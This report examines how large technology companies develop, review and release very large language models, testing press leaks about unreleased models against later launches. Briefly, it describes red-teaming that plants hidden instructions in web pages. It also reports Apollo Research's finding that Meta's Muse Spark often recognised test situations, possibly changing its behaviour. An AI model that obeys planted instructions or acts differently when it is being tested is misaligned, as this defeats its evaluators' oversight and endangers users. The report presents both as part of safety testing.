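# Unreleased large language models at big technology companies: what reports reveal and how safety review affects launch dates

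## Who builds very large language models and how one reaches the public

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta all train such models, and the public often first hears of a very large one through a press report or a leak. The four companies compete with one another and with two younger firms, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. They also carry out safety reviews, which are the tests, judgements and sign-offs a company requires before it uses or releases a model. When rivals hurry to launch, does safety review change what they release and when, or have they already decided both for business reasons?

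### The four companies and their ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft sells Windows and office software, and rents out computing power in its data centres under the name Azure. It long relied on OpenAI for its most capable models, but an agreement in April 2026 loosened that arrangement. According to the terms published by Microsoft (2026), the company keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI may now sell its products through any cloud provider, though they still launch first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue, while OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft one through 2030, up to a cap. Quartz (2026) gave the rate as 20%, based on one unnamed person who spoke to CNBC. The payments no longer depend on whether OpenAI has built "artificial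 general intelligence", an AI system that rivals or exceeds human intelligence.

Microsoft still gains when OpenAI does well. It held 27% of OpenAI in April, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026), citing Microsoft's quarterly filing, reported that OpenAI also brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to 30 September, about 11% of its total. Microsoft is also building its own frontier models, which are models at or near the highest general capability of their time. Ali Farhadi, who leads its Superintelligence team, described this work as a long-term mission of self-sufficiency in an interview for *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026).

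Amazon is an online retailer and, through Amazon Web Services (AWS), one of the three largest cloud providers. Its main role in AI so far has been hosting other firms' models. In April 2026 Amazon announced a $5 billion investment in Anthropic, on top of an earlier $8 billion, with up to $20 billion more tied to commercial milestones. Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity. Lichtenberg (2026) later reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing in November sets a minimum of $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, "regardless of actual usage". Lichtenberg put Amazon's total investment by then at about $18 billion, which suggests Amazon had already invested about $5 billion of the conditional money. Amazon's stake at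 the listing was 14.6%.

Amazon also backs OpenAI. In February 2026, the two companies announced a $50 billion investment, starting with $15 billion, with the rest dependent on conditions. OpenAI agreed to use 2 gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, and to work with Amazon on customised models for Amazon's applications. The companies also expanded an existing $38 billion cloud contract by $100 billion over eight years, GeekWire reported. Microsoft objected to the arrangement but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), and two months later its own agreement with OpenAI stopped being exclusive.

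Amazon builds its own models even though it has two such suppliers. In December 2026 it presented Ergo, an open-weights model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) quotes analysts who say that Amazon often makes an in-house version of a service it already resells, and competes on price and efficiency.

Google earns most of its money from advertising, sells cloud computing, and builds the Gemini models for its own products and its cloud customers. It also owns a large share of Anthropic, which builds one of Gemini's main rivals. Google held 13.4% of Anthropic at the listing, by Lichtenberg's account, and Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033. OpenAI has also used Google's cloud, under a deal from the summer of 2025. Google and Microsoft both bought stock when Anthropic (2026) sold $26 billion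 of it privately alongside its public offering. Anthropic owes Microsoft's cloud at least $44.9 billion, according to the newsletter writer Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is not part of any of these deals. It makes most of its money from advertising and wants models for its own apps. It has published the weights of some of its models but not others.

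In its prospectus, Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as firms that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Amazon and Google own non-voting shares, so they cannot vote to speed up or delay an Anthropic launch. Their influence comes from chips and sales. Anthropic made 11% of its revenue through cloud marketplaces in 2023 and about 44% between January and September 2026, as Lichtenberg reported. Anthropic also warns that the cloud providers may put their own computing needs first. A company's launch can therefore wait for computing capacity in a competitor's data centre, even though that competitor may profit from the launch.

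### Parameters, tokens and experts

Press reports usually describe an unreleased model by its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it processes each token through a long series of calculations with those parameters.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters to process each token. It contains many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. For example, a model might have 10 billion parameters that work on every token, plus ten experts of 10 billion parameters each. If the router selects two experts per token, the model has 110 billion parameters in total but only 30 billion active parameters, meaning those that process a given token.

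The difference between total and active parameters affects how much compute a model needs. Processing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, so this model needs about 60 billion operations, while a model of the same total size without experts would need 220 billion. Both need the same memory for their parameters, because all 110 billion must be available for the router to select. For training, a common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token. With 10 trillion tokens of text, training takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13, or 1.8 × 10^24 operations. If a report mentions "a trillion parameters" without specifying whether they are total or active, a reader's estimate of the compute can therefore be off by a factor of several.

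Even an accurate parameter count is a weak guide to what a model can do. Capability also depends on the amount and quality of the training data, the later stages of training, how long the model can work on an answer, and which tools it can use. Ergo, for example, is very large, yet Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Herrera that it keeps Amazon in the game but "doesn’t leapfrog anyone". How dangerous a model is also depends on which harmful skills it has, what safeguards surround it, who can use it, and whether it can act on other computer systems. A small model that is good at finding security holes and has no safeguards could do more damage than a far larger model without that skill.

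### From plan to public release

The stages below come roughly in order, though in practice they overlap, and a bad result late on can send a model back.

**Planning.** A team chooses the model's size, its training data and the chips it will train on, often after experiments with smaller models. Reviewers have no model to test yet, but they can examine forecasts of its abilities, the proposed data and the security of the computers that will hold the parameters. Almost everything can still change at this stage. The company could leave certain dangerous material out of the data, train a smaller model, or not start training.

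During **pre-training**, which takes weeks or months, the model learns to predict tokens across an enormous body of data. The largest runs need vast numbers of chips. Project Rainier, a cluster Anthropic uses to train Claude, launched with nearly half a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Engineers save copies of the model along the way for reviewers to test, but the results may understate the model's abilities because at this stage it continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. The company can still pause the run, tighten security or change the remaining training data, but removing something the model has already learned is much harder.

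Pre-training produces a base model, which engineers then make useful and restrain through post-training. They show it good answers and reward it for solving tasks or behaving as they want. Tests become far more informative at this stage because the model can follow instructions and use tools. Many faults are also comparatively easy to correct. If the model gives dangerous advice or deceives its users, engineers can change the examples or rewards and train it again without repeating the months of pre-training.

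Staff often begin to use a model before the public can, for instance to write the company's own software. A review at this stage, called internal deployment, should cover the model's access to code, confidential files, the internet and the systems that train its successors. The company can cut off that access, log the model's actions or let only certain teams use it. If the only review comes just before public release, it is too late to prevent any harm the model has already done inside the company.

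**Testing.** Automated tests give a model thousands of standard questions or tasks. In red teaming, experts try to make the model do harm. They might coax it past its refusals to get help with a weapon, or plant hidden instructions in a web page that it will read. A successful attack proves that the harm is possible. If the attacks fail, other testers, or the same ones with more time, might still succeed. Based on the findings, the developer may do more post-training, filter the model's inputs and outputs, or reconsider who should have access.

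An executive or a committee decides whether the evidence is good enough, and can approve the launch, attach conditions, ask for more work or refuse. By now the company has spent most of the money and may have promised customers a date, so it is much easier to require a stronger filter than a new base model. Developers commonly publish a system card at launch, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. Outsiders can use it to check the company's reasoning, but a card published on launch day comes too late for them to influence the decision.

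In a **staged release**, selected users get the model first. Reviewers can then study real use, including attempts at misuse that testers didn't anticipate, and the company can widen access, maintain it or end the trial. Even when the public launch is delayed, some customers may already have the model. A model released to the public in June, for example, may have been in use by selected customers since April.

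After general release, the company can still add filters, close accounts or withdraw the model if it runs only on computers that the company or its cloud partners control. Anthropic sells Claude on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a withdrawal there would involve three other firms. If the company releases the model's parameters as open weights, people who download them can alter them, remove safeguards and keep their copies, and the company cannot recall them. Nearly all the benefit of reviewing such a model therefore has to come before publication.

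Reviewers have the most room to change a model at the start of this sequence, before they know much about it, and large changes have become expensive by the time they know it best, near the end. A review consisting only of a final check would therefore tend to affect safeguards and access more than the model itself.

### Four reasons for a delay

When a model appears later than expected, or not at all, safety is only one possible cause.

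The model may score lower than a rival's model or its own predecessor, in which case the company trains it further.

A company may lack the money or chips to serve millions of people with a model that works well in the laboratory. Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that rising demand had strained its infrastructure and hurt reliability at peak hours. Long contracts create pressure to release models, because Anthropic must pay the $276.2 billion it has committed to three cloud providers whether or not it uses the capacity. It can, however, use waiting chips for other work.

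Poor product fit is a less visible reason for not releasing a capable model. The model may be too slow for an assistant or duplicate something the company already sells. Microsoft has aimed some of its models at particular uses, such as transcription, and a very large general model would not suit every such use.

Finally, a review may find a danger that the company wants to reduce before it launches.

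News reports often mention that a model is late without explaining why. Even insiders may disagree about the cause, since the reasons overlap. For example, an assistant that ignores instructions is both a weak product and a safety problem, and the extra training to correct it also uses scarce chips.

A more exact test is to ask when the model would have come out if the safety review had taken no time. Suppose the model performs well enough by 1 March, the product is ready on 10 March and the chips are available on 20 March. A review that ends on 15 March causes no delay, however thorough it is. One that ends on 5 April delays the launch by 16 days, because the model could otherwise have come out on 20 March. Outsiders rarely know all four dates. The calculation also misses reviews that managers allowed for in the original schedule, and changes to safeguards or access that didn't affect the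 date. Whether a launch was on time or late is therefore only weak evidence of whether the review had an effect.

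## Press reports of unreleased models, checked against what was launched

Outsiders learn most of what they know about an unreleased model from source-based reports, which are news stories based on unnamed people or internal documents rather than company announcements. Five such reports, published between November 2023 and October 2026, made claims about code names, parameter counts, release dates or quality that were specific enough to compare with later events. Together they cover all four companies.

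### Amazon's Olympus

On 8 November 2023, Reuters reported that Amazon was training a language model with 2 trillion parameters, code-named Olympus. Rohit Prasad, who had previously run the voice assistant Alexa, led the team. Two people familiar with the project, speaking anonymously, said Amazon had no specific timeline for releasing the model. Amazon declined to comment, according to the Reuters text in iTnews Asia's *Amazon dedicates team to train ambitious AI model*.

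Reuters compared Amazon's Olympus with OpenAI's GPT-4, which reportedly had 1 trillion parameters. On the same day, SiliconANGLE's *Amazon reportedly building ‘Olympus’ language model with 2 trillion parameters* (2023) put GPT-4 at about the same size as Olympus. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, so both outlets were comparing unconfirmed figures.

Later reports described Olympus quite differently, and Thompson (2024) collected several of them in *Amazon Nova (formerly Olympus)*. In June 2024, a former scientist on Alexa's language model told Fortune that Olympus was "a joke" and that the largest model in progress had 470 billion parameters. Less than two weeks later, Business Insider described Olympus as the model behind Metis, a secret chatbot project. By the end of November, The Information was reporting that Olympus could process images and video and search video archives, according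 to Nover's *Amazon is set to announce its newest AI model*. All these reports could have been accurate when they were published, because a company can keep a code name while replacing the model it refers to. If Amazon did this, no single launch can show what "Olympus" referred to in 2023.

Amazon launched its Nova models on 3 December 2024, almost 13 months after the Reuters story, and did not publish their size. Observers disagreed about whether Nova was Olympus. Smol AI assumed it was and headlined its newsletter issue *Olympus has dropped*, while Tom's Guide's *Amazon is going all-in on generative AI with new models* described Olympus as a separate model for video and images that Amazon was still developing. Analysts at theCUBE Research thought that parts of Olympus might have gone into Nova. Prasad told Goldman (2024) that the new name signalled a new and very different generation of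 models. Goldman's article, *Amazon's new Nova models are part of its master plan*, doesn't mention Olympus.

Thompson tried to match the two by size. From benchmark scores, he estimated that Nova Premier, which Amazon released in April 2025, has 470 billion parameters. He then argued that a dense model of that size, in which every parameter is used for every token, is roughly equivalent to a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion. This would reconcile the two leaked figures, but it confirms neither, because a parameter count can't be estimated precisely from benchmark scores. His estimate is also the same figure the former scientist had given Fortune, so it may not be independent of the leak.

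James Hamilton, a senior Amazon engineer, said in a talk in early 2024 that the company had trained a dense model with 200 billion parameters, and he called that run "1 gen old". A next model with 2 trillion parameters would have been ten times as large, which is more plausible if the figure counted all the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Amazon published the size of Ergo, but that model came three years after the report.

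### Microsoft's MAI-1

In May 2024, The Information reported that Microsoft was training MAI-1, its first in-house model since investing more than $10 billion in OpenAI that was large enough to compete with the best from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The reporter, Aaron Holmes, cited two Microsoft employees with knowledge of the work and put the model's size at roughly 500 billion parameters. Mustafa Suleyman was overseeing it. Microsoft had hired him two months earlier, along with most of the staff of his start-up, Inflection, but the employees said MAI-1 was separate from the models Inflection had already released.

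Ten months later, Bloomberg reported that test results suggested Microsoft's MAI models were competitive with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. *Microsoft creates in-house AI models it believes rival OpenAI's* (Day, 2025) attributes that claim to one unnamed person. A Microsoft spokesperson replied that the company was using "a mix of models", including some from its own AI division, but did not address the comparison with OpenAI.

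Microsoft opened a model called MAI-1-preview to public testing in August 2025, about 15 months after the first report. Its name matches the reported one, so the two are easier to link than Olympus and Nova, although 15 months is long enough that Microsoft may have started again. Microsoft didn't publish a parameter count for MAI-1-preview, so the reported figure of 500 billion remains unconfirmed. The Information also didn't specify whether it meant total or active parameters.

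### Meta's Behemoth

Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth itself, so later leaks concerned only its progress. On 5 April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) introduced two smaller models that anyone could download, Scout and Maverick, and previewed Behemoth, which was still in training. That day, Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4* (2025) listed Behemoth's published figures as 288 billion active parameters, 16 experts and 2 trillion total parameters. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of Meta's public documents, gives the total from the same announcement as "nearly 2T".

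In mid-May, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had planned to release Behemoth at its developer conference in April, then postponed it to June, and then to "fall or later". Engineers were struggling to improve it significantly, and some employees doubted that the gains over earlier models justified a public release. *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) says that senior executives blamed the Llama 4 team. Meta declined to comment to the Journal, as The Decoder noted, and had never publicly committed to a date. The April and June targets, like the delays, therefore come from press reports.

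On 14 July, the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth, had delayed it because of poor internal performance and was considering abandoning it. Some senior staff now favoured a closed model, according to *Meta Plans to Abandon Llama 4 Behemoth. But Why?* (2025). Meta never released Behemoth, which Lockwood's *Llama 4* lists as aborted. However, Meta trained Maverick, which it did release, partly to imitate Behemoth's predictions, a method called distillation.

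Meta claimed that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks, but nobody outside the company could test the model. The Journal's account of disappointed engineers doesn't contradict Meta's claim, since a model can win on some benchmarks and still improve too little elsewhere to be worth the cost of running it. Meta's published scores also deserve some caution. Kahn (2026) reports in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that the company later admitted using specially tuned, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise some scores.

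Some coverage of the delay also got the model's size wrong. Crouse (2025), in *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch*, called Behemoth "a 288-billion-parameter large language model", although a caption in the same article correctly gives 288 billion as the number of active parameters. Engadget's *Meta's 'Behemoth' Llama 4 model might still be months away* also reported this correctly. The mistake understates Behemoth's total size by a factor of about seven and would make it smaller than Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters in total, although Meta presented Behemoth as by far the largest of the family.

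The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Meta's account of Behemoth describes a training mixture of more than 30 trillion tokens. If the model processed 30 trillion, the rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives about 5 × 10^25 operations. Someone who used the total of 2 trillion parameters instead would get 3.6 × 10^26, and might conclude that Meta had used seven times as much computing as it did. Readers could make either mistake with the reported sizes of Olympus and MAI-1.

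### Avocado and Muse Spark

In December 2025, reporters learned that Meta was working on a text model code-named Avocado and planned to launch it in the first quarter of 2026 (wire story in LexisNexis, *Meta delays rollout of new AI model code-named 'Avocado'*). On 12 March, three people told the New York Times that Meta had delayed the release from March to at least May. Reuters could not immediately verify this (Rajan, 2026, *Meta delays rollout of new AI model, NYT reports*). It then found its own source, who said that the model would be released in May or June and that its performance fell between that of Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 (Reuters, 2026, *Meta pushes AI model 'Avocado' rollout to May or later, NYT reports*).

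The Times explained the delay in more detail, reporting that Avocado trailed the leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in internal tests of reasoning, programming and writing. The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado* recounted that Meta's leaders had also discussed temporarily licensing Gemini but had not decided.

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April, 27 days after the report and about three weeks before the earliest date in it. Reuters' *Meta unveils first AI model from costly superintelligence team* (2026) described Muse Spark as part of a family of models known internally as Avocado. CNBC, quoted in Currier's *Meta debuts new AI model, attempting to catch Google, OpenAI* (2026), wrote that Muse Spark itself was originally code-named Avocado. If Avocado was Muse Spark, the March report's sources were right that Meta would miss March but wrong about May. If Avocado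 was a family, they might have meant a larger model in it, since Meta called Muse Spark "small and fast by design". It's also possible that in March Meta planned to launch in May and later changed its mind.

The benchmark results that Meta published at launch broadly fit the leaked assessment. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, Muse Spark scored 89.5%, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro at 94.3%, GPT-5.4 at 92.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 92.7%. Meta also acknowledged weaknesses in coding and in long autonomous tasks, but Muse Spark beat all three rivals on a hard set of health questions. Meta had several more weeks to improve the model before launch, so these results can't show how the early March version performed. Meta did not disclose Muse Spark's size.

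### Google's Carbon

Around 9 October 2026, Business Insider reported that Google employees were testing a new version of Gemini 4 under the code name Carbon. Google had announced another version, Gemini 4 Argon, on 1 October but had not yet made it available to the public. The reporters had more evidence than in the other cases, because they had seen internal documents, screenshots and staff messages and had spoken to employees. *编程体验接近Opus 5.5？* (杨, 2026) recounts that one employee said Carbon felt like Claude Opus 5.5 for coding, but that a proper judgement needed more testing. Google declined to comment.

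The documents also showed that a code name can be an unreliable guide to a model's release name. Google had chosen a model known internally as Barium-B for release as Argon, according to *谷歌Gemini 4“Argon”即将发布，消息称内部测试“Carbon”新版本* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Business Insider therefore left open whether Carbon would become an update to Argon or a separate model.

The reported model became a separate model with the same name. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, 19 days after the report, and initially gave it only to some cyber defenders (HelenTech, *Google、新 AI モデル「Gemini 4 Carbon」を発表*, 2026). It made the model generally available on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). According to *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026), Carbon's benchmark results led the industry when Google first presented it. The employees'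 enthusiasm was therefore reasonable, although the finished model may have differed from the one they had tried.

### Which claims held up

The table sets out the five reports and what followed.

| Model | Report | Sources | Main claim | Company's response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympus (Amazon) | Reuters, 8 November 2023 | Two unnamed people | In training, with 2 trillion parameters; no release date | Declined to comment | Nova, 3 December 2024, almost 13 months later; size unpublished, link to Olympus uncertain |
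| MAI-1 (Microsoft) | The Information, May 2024 | Two unnamed employees | In training, with about 500 billion parameters | In March 2025, acknowledged using its own models among others | MAI-1-preview, August 2025, about 15 months later; size unpublished |
| Behemoth (Meta) | Wall Street Journal, May 2025 | Unnamed insiders | Release moved from April to June, then to autumn or later, over weak gains | Declined to comment | No release |
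| Avocado (Meta) | New York Times, 12 March 2026 | Three unnamed people | Release moved from March to at least May; model behind leading rivals | Had lowered expectations in January | Muse Spark, 8 April 2026, 27 days later; size unpublished |
| Carbon (Google) | Business Insider, about 9 October 2026 | Employees, internal documents, screenshots and messages | In internal testing; coding similar to Claude Opus 5.5 | Declined to comment | Gemini 4 Carbon, announced 28 October 2026, 19 days later |

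The reports were most reliable about whether a project existed. Meta had already announced Behemoth, so only the other four reports test this claim. Microsoft and Google later used the reported names in public, and news organisations linked Avocado to Muse Spark. Olympus is the uncertain case. However, readers learn little from a report that only says a large technology company is training a bigger model, because anyone could guess that without a source. A code name that later appears on a product is better evidence that the reporter's sources knew about the project.

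Claims that a launch had slipped also held up, as far as anyone can check. Behemoth missed April and June, and Avocado missed March. But the new dates were wrong both times: Behemoth never came out, and Muse Spark came out earlier than reported. A source can know that managers have given up on this month's launch, but the new date depends on future training results and decisions.

In both of Meta's cases, the original launch date also came from a leak. The delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro can be confirmed without inside sources, because Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had publicly said that it would arrive in June 2026. According to *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026), it had still not launched on 3 September, when Google's website listed it as "coming soon". The Wall Street Journal's sources gave a reason for the delay, saying that Google had discarded candidate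 models because they improved too little over Flash, its smaller and cheaper line.

None of the reported sizes can be checked. Of the five, only Behemoth's is reliable, and it came from Meta. Companies have little reason to correct a wrong number, because a correction would reveal the right one. A wrong count can therefore circulate for years, and other writers may base estimates on it, as Thompson may have done with Nova.

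Claims about quality are slightly easier to check because benchmark results are available at launch, but these claims usually describe an early version that outsiders never see. They are almost impossible to disprove, because if the finished model does better than the leak suggested, the source may have been wrong or the company may have improved the model.

### How the news gets out

Unnamed sources can explain a company's reasons, which documents often leave out. But readers can't question these sources, and several of them may be repeating what they heard in the same meeting. The number of outlets carrying a story is an even poorer guide to its accuracy, because dozens of articles on Behemoth's delay would still be one piece of evidence if they all repeated the Wall Street Journal. Reuters' separate source on Avocado was more useful because it gave the Times report some independent support.

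Leaked memos and remarks from staff meetings preserve exact words. In one memo, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company to close its gap in AI agents and turn its models into "primary developers" of code, Shao wrote, citing The Information. Such a memo is good evidence of what a leader wanted employees to hear, but weaker evidence about the models, because a leader who wants people to work faster has a reason to stress how far behind the company is.

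Companies also expose documents by accident. Fortune reported on 26 March 2026 that Anthropic had acknowledged testing a new model that represented a "step change" in capabilities, after a data leak revealed it. The leaked material included drafts about Claude Mythos. Within two weeks, Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos publicly because it was so powerful, according to Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset*. Amazon and Google had declined to comment on claims from unnamed sources, but companies find it much harder to ignore their own documents. Even so, a draft records what its writers were considering at the time, and the company may still change the plan.

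Reporters can also find unreleased models by searching the code of public software. Before Google's developer conference in 2026, a Forbes contributor found seven hidden models for Gemini Live, Google's voice assistant, in the code of the Google app. Google controlled access to them from its servers, and they were probably part of an internal testing tool, according to PulseAugur's *Google tests hidden Gemini Live AI models with varied capabilities*. Anyone with the same version of the app can repeat the search, so readers don't have to trust a source. But a name in the code doesn't reveal a model's size, and the seven names could refer to small variations on one model.

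Public test sites, where users compare answers from different models, can also reveal models early and let outsiders try them. However, the model on the site may differ from the one the company launches. The Decoder noted that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 to a popular chatbot leaderboard and released a different one.

### What never reaches the press

All of this evidence comes from models that somebody talked about or a company exposed. The public never learns of models that were abandoned in secret, so the five cases can't show how often large projects fail, or why. Suppose a company trains ten models, launches six, drops two because they are weak and stops two after a safety review. If engineers complain to reporters about the weak ones, but the few people who know about the other two keep quiet, the public hears only of the two failures caused by weak performance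 and doesn't learn that safety review stopped just as many models.

The bias could also run the other way. A company that wants to appear careful has a reason to publicise a model it holds back for safety, but little reason to publicise one that was disappointing. The public knows about Behemoth's failure partly because Meta had already announced the model. Similarly, because outsiders already knew the name Claude 3.5 Opus, they could notice that Anthropic never released it.

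Accurate reports are also easier to notice than inaccurate ones. After Nova's launch, writers could look back for an earlier rumour that fitted it. If Amazon had launched nothing, nobody could have told whether the Reuters sources had been wrong or Amazon had cancelled a real project. A count of successful reports therefore tends to overstate how reliable such reports are.

The people who speak to reporters have motives too. The scientist who called Olympus a joke had left Amazon, and may have seen the model's problems clearly, held a grudge or known only part of the work. Former employees also gave some of the explanation for Gemini's delay in The Next Web's *Google’s next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule*, blaming competing factions and engineers who wanted important code to be written by people. A Google spokesperson replied that the company was "shipping quickly across a wide range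 of models". Half a dozen current and former employees of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, told Axios for *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) that poor morale was contributing to the delays. These explanations can all be partly true, but unhappy employees are more likely to notice and mention the ones that concern them.

Sources may also have reasons to overstate a model's abilities. Two months after Microsoft and OpenAI announced a renegotiated agreement, an unnamed person told Bloomberg that Microsoft's models could compete with OpenAI's. A strong in-house alternative would have helped Microsoft in any further bargaining. There is no evidence that this was why the person spoke, but the possibility is a reason to give less weight to a single favourable source.

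Safety review hardly appears in these stories. Reuters did not mention it in its reporting on Olympus, and neither did IT之家 in its account of the Carbon report. Reports attributed the delays to Behemoth and Avocado to weak performance. If that is correct, safety review was probably not delaying the models at that point.

The lack of any mention of safety review in these reports is still weak evidence that review had no effect. Reuters and The Information learned of Olympus and MAI-1 during training, long before a final safety decision would have been due. Engineers who discuss benchmark scores with reporters may know little about the review, and an approval is rarely news. Vague wording can also obscure a review. When journalists wrote that Google was still testing Gemini 3.5 Pro, the tests could have concerned its coding, its safety or both.

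Leaks can leave out a lot, as they did with Muse Spark, then known as Avocado. Accounts of its delay in March concentrated on its scores against rivals. When it launched in April, Kahn reported that Meta had put it through extensive safety evaluation under its updated framework. An outside evaluator, Apollo Research, had found that Muse Spark recognised test situations more often than any other model it had observed. Meta investigated, found early evidence that this might affect behaviour in a small set of tests, and decided that it was "not a blocking concern for release".

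## What the companies have published about building their largest models

The leaks about Olympus and MAI-1 revealed little beyond a parameter count. Microsoft has since published far more detail about two of its models. Microsoft AI (2026) announced the larger one, MAI-Base-2, on 15 October 2026. It is a mixture of experts with 2.8 trillion total parameters, 80 billion of them active, and was trained on about 50 trillion tokens. Pre-training took 38 days in August and September on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*.

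Microsoft intends to turn MAI-Base-2, a base model, into its next generation of products. The company has described the previous base model, MAI-Base-1, in more detail. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) covers the whole process, from collecting web pages to the finished reasoning model of the same name.

### Filtering and mixing the data

Microsoft took the text for MAI-Base-1 from web pages, PDFs, books, journals and public code on GitHub, and licensed some of it from data providers. Its software separates the useful text of each web page from menus and footers, then discards spam, adult material and other unwanted content.

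The engineers spend most of the remaining effort removing duplicates, because a large model tends to memorise repeated text and learn less from it. Besides exact copies, which are easy to find, they remove near-copies, pages that a website generated from a single template, and documents that different people wrote independently but say almost the same thing, such as solutions to a common programming exercise. They also try to remove AI-written text and copies of public benchmark questions. Microsoft AI acknowledges that some benchmark questions still get through, which is one reason it relies on private tests during development. Finally, the engineers filter the whole collection for personal information and safety.

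This left 29.2 trillion unique tokens, from which Microsoft assembled a main training run of 30 trillion. Code made up 55% of the run. The run used the best mathematical text, about 300 billion tokens, more than five times on average, but included only about half of the general web text. Microsoft withholds the full list of datasets and suppliers, citing privacy, legal, safety and competitive reasons.

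To choose these proportions, the team trained several thousand small models on different mixtures and compared the results. But results from small models can fail to hold for large ones. In an earlier generation, small models predicted scientific text better after training on a mixture rich in science than on one rich in code. Microsoft then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture, for about 20 trillion tokens. The science-rich mixture led at first, but the code-rich one overtook it midway. The team suspects that two repetitive sources in the science mixture helped small models more than large ones.

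Safety reviewers rely on similar forecasts when they assess a model that has not been built. If results from small models can mislead engineers about how well a larger model will predict scientific text, which is easy to measure, reviewers should be at least as cautious about using small models to forecast dangerous abilities.

### Experts, chips and the step to MAI-Base-2

MAI-Base-1 has 78 layers. In every second layer, a router picks 8 of 512 experts to process each token. The other layers use all their parameters for every token.

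Microsoft spread each layer's 512 experts over 64 chips in one rack, eight to a chip, so that tokens travel between experts over the rack's fast internal connections. The main run used 8,192 chips, or 128 racks' worth at 64 chips each. Each rack also holds eight spare chips, for a total of 72, because hardware fails often in a cluster this large. The software saves copies of the model frequently, so a failure loses only the work done since the last copy.

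A mixture of experts can leave much of this hardware idle. If the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, other chips have to wait for the ones holding those experts. For this reason, Microsoft put experts in only half of MAI-Base-1's layers. In its tests, a version with experts in every layer learned about as much per arithmetic operation but took roughly 22% longer to train to the same result.

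For MAI-Base-2, the engineers improved how chips share memory and work. Le Monde Informatique reports that the expert layers now use 35% of the chips' computing capacity, up from 24%, and that Microsoft could therefore put experts in every layer. The team also changed the optimizer, which uses the model's errors to adjust its parameters.

| | MAI-Base-1 | MAI-Base-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 962 billion | 2.8 trillion |
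| Active parameters | 35 billion | 80 billion |
| Training tokens | 33.6 trillion | About 50 trillion |
| GB200 chips | 8,192 | 16,000 |
| Layers with experts | Every second layer | Every layer |
| Optimizer | AdamW | Muon |
| Estimated training compute | 7.0 × 10^24 operations | 2.4 × 10^25 operations |

The token count for MAI-Base-1 includes 3.55 trillion tokens of "mid-training", a stage that used a higher-quality selection of the same data and increased the length of documents the model could handle.

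### Estimating the training compute

The estimates in the table use the rule of six operations per active parameter per token. Two of the six go into predicting the next token, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. The other four go into working out how each parameter should change. For MAI-Base-2, this gives:

6 × 80 billion × 50 trillion = 2.4 × 10^25 operations

The number of chips and the training time can be used to check the estimate of total operations. Running 16,000 chips for 38 days is 5.25 × 10^10 chip-seconds, which works out to about 460 trillion operations per second for each chip. Microsoft AI puts the GB200's peak speed at 2,500 trillion, so the chips would have averaged about 18% of their peak. The company sustained a little over 20% while developing MAI-Base-1, so the result is plausible. A result of 1% or 90% would have meant that one of the published figures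 was wrong.

The true total is probably somewhat higher than 2.4 × 10^25 because the formula leaves out attention, the calculations by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. If the chips had sustained the 35% reported for the expert layers for all 38 days, they would have performed 4.6 × 10^25 operations. Both figures are above 10^25, the level at which European rules begin to apply to a model, and below 10^26, the level at which Californian rules do.

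Anthropic's models may be of a similar scale. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, often far fewer. He also said that outsiders tend to overestimate the number.

The formula also covers only the final training run, and experiments can require almost as much computation. The two models that Microsoft trained to compare data mixtures would together have taken about 5.5 × 10^24 operations, close to the 6.3 × 10^24 of MAI-Base-1's main run.

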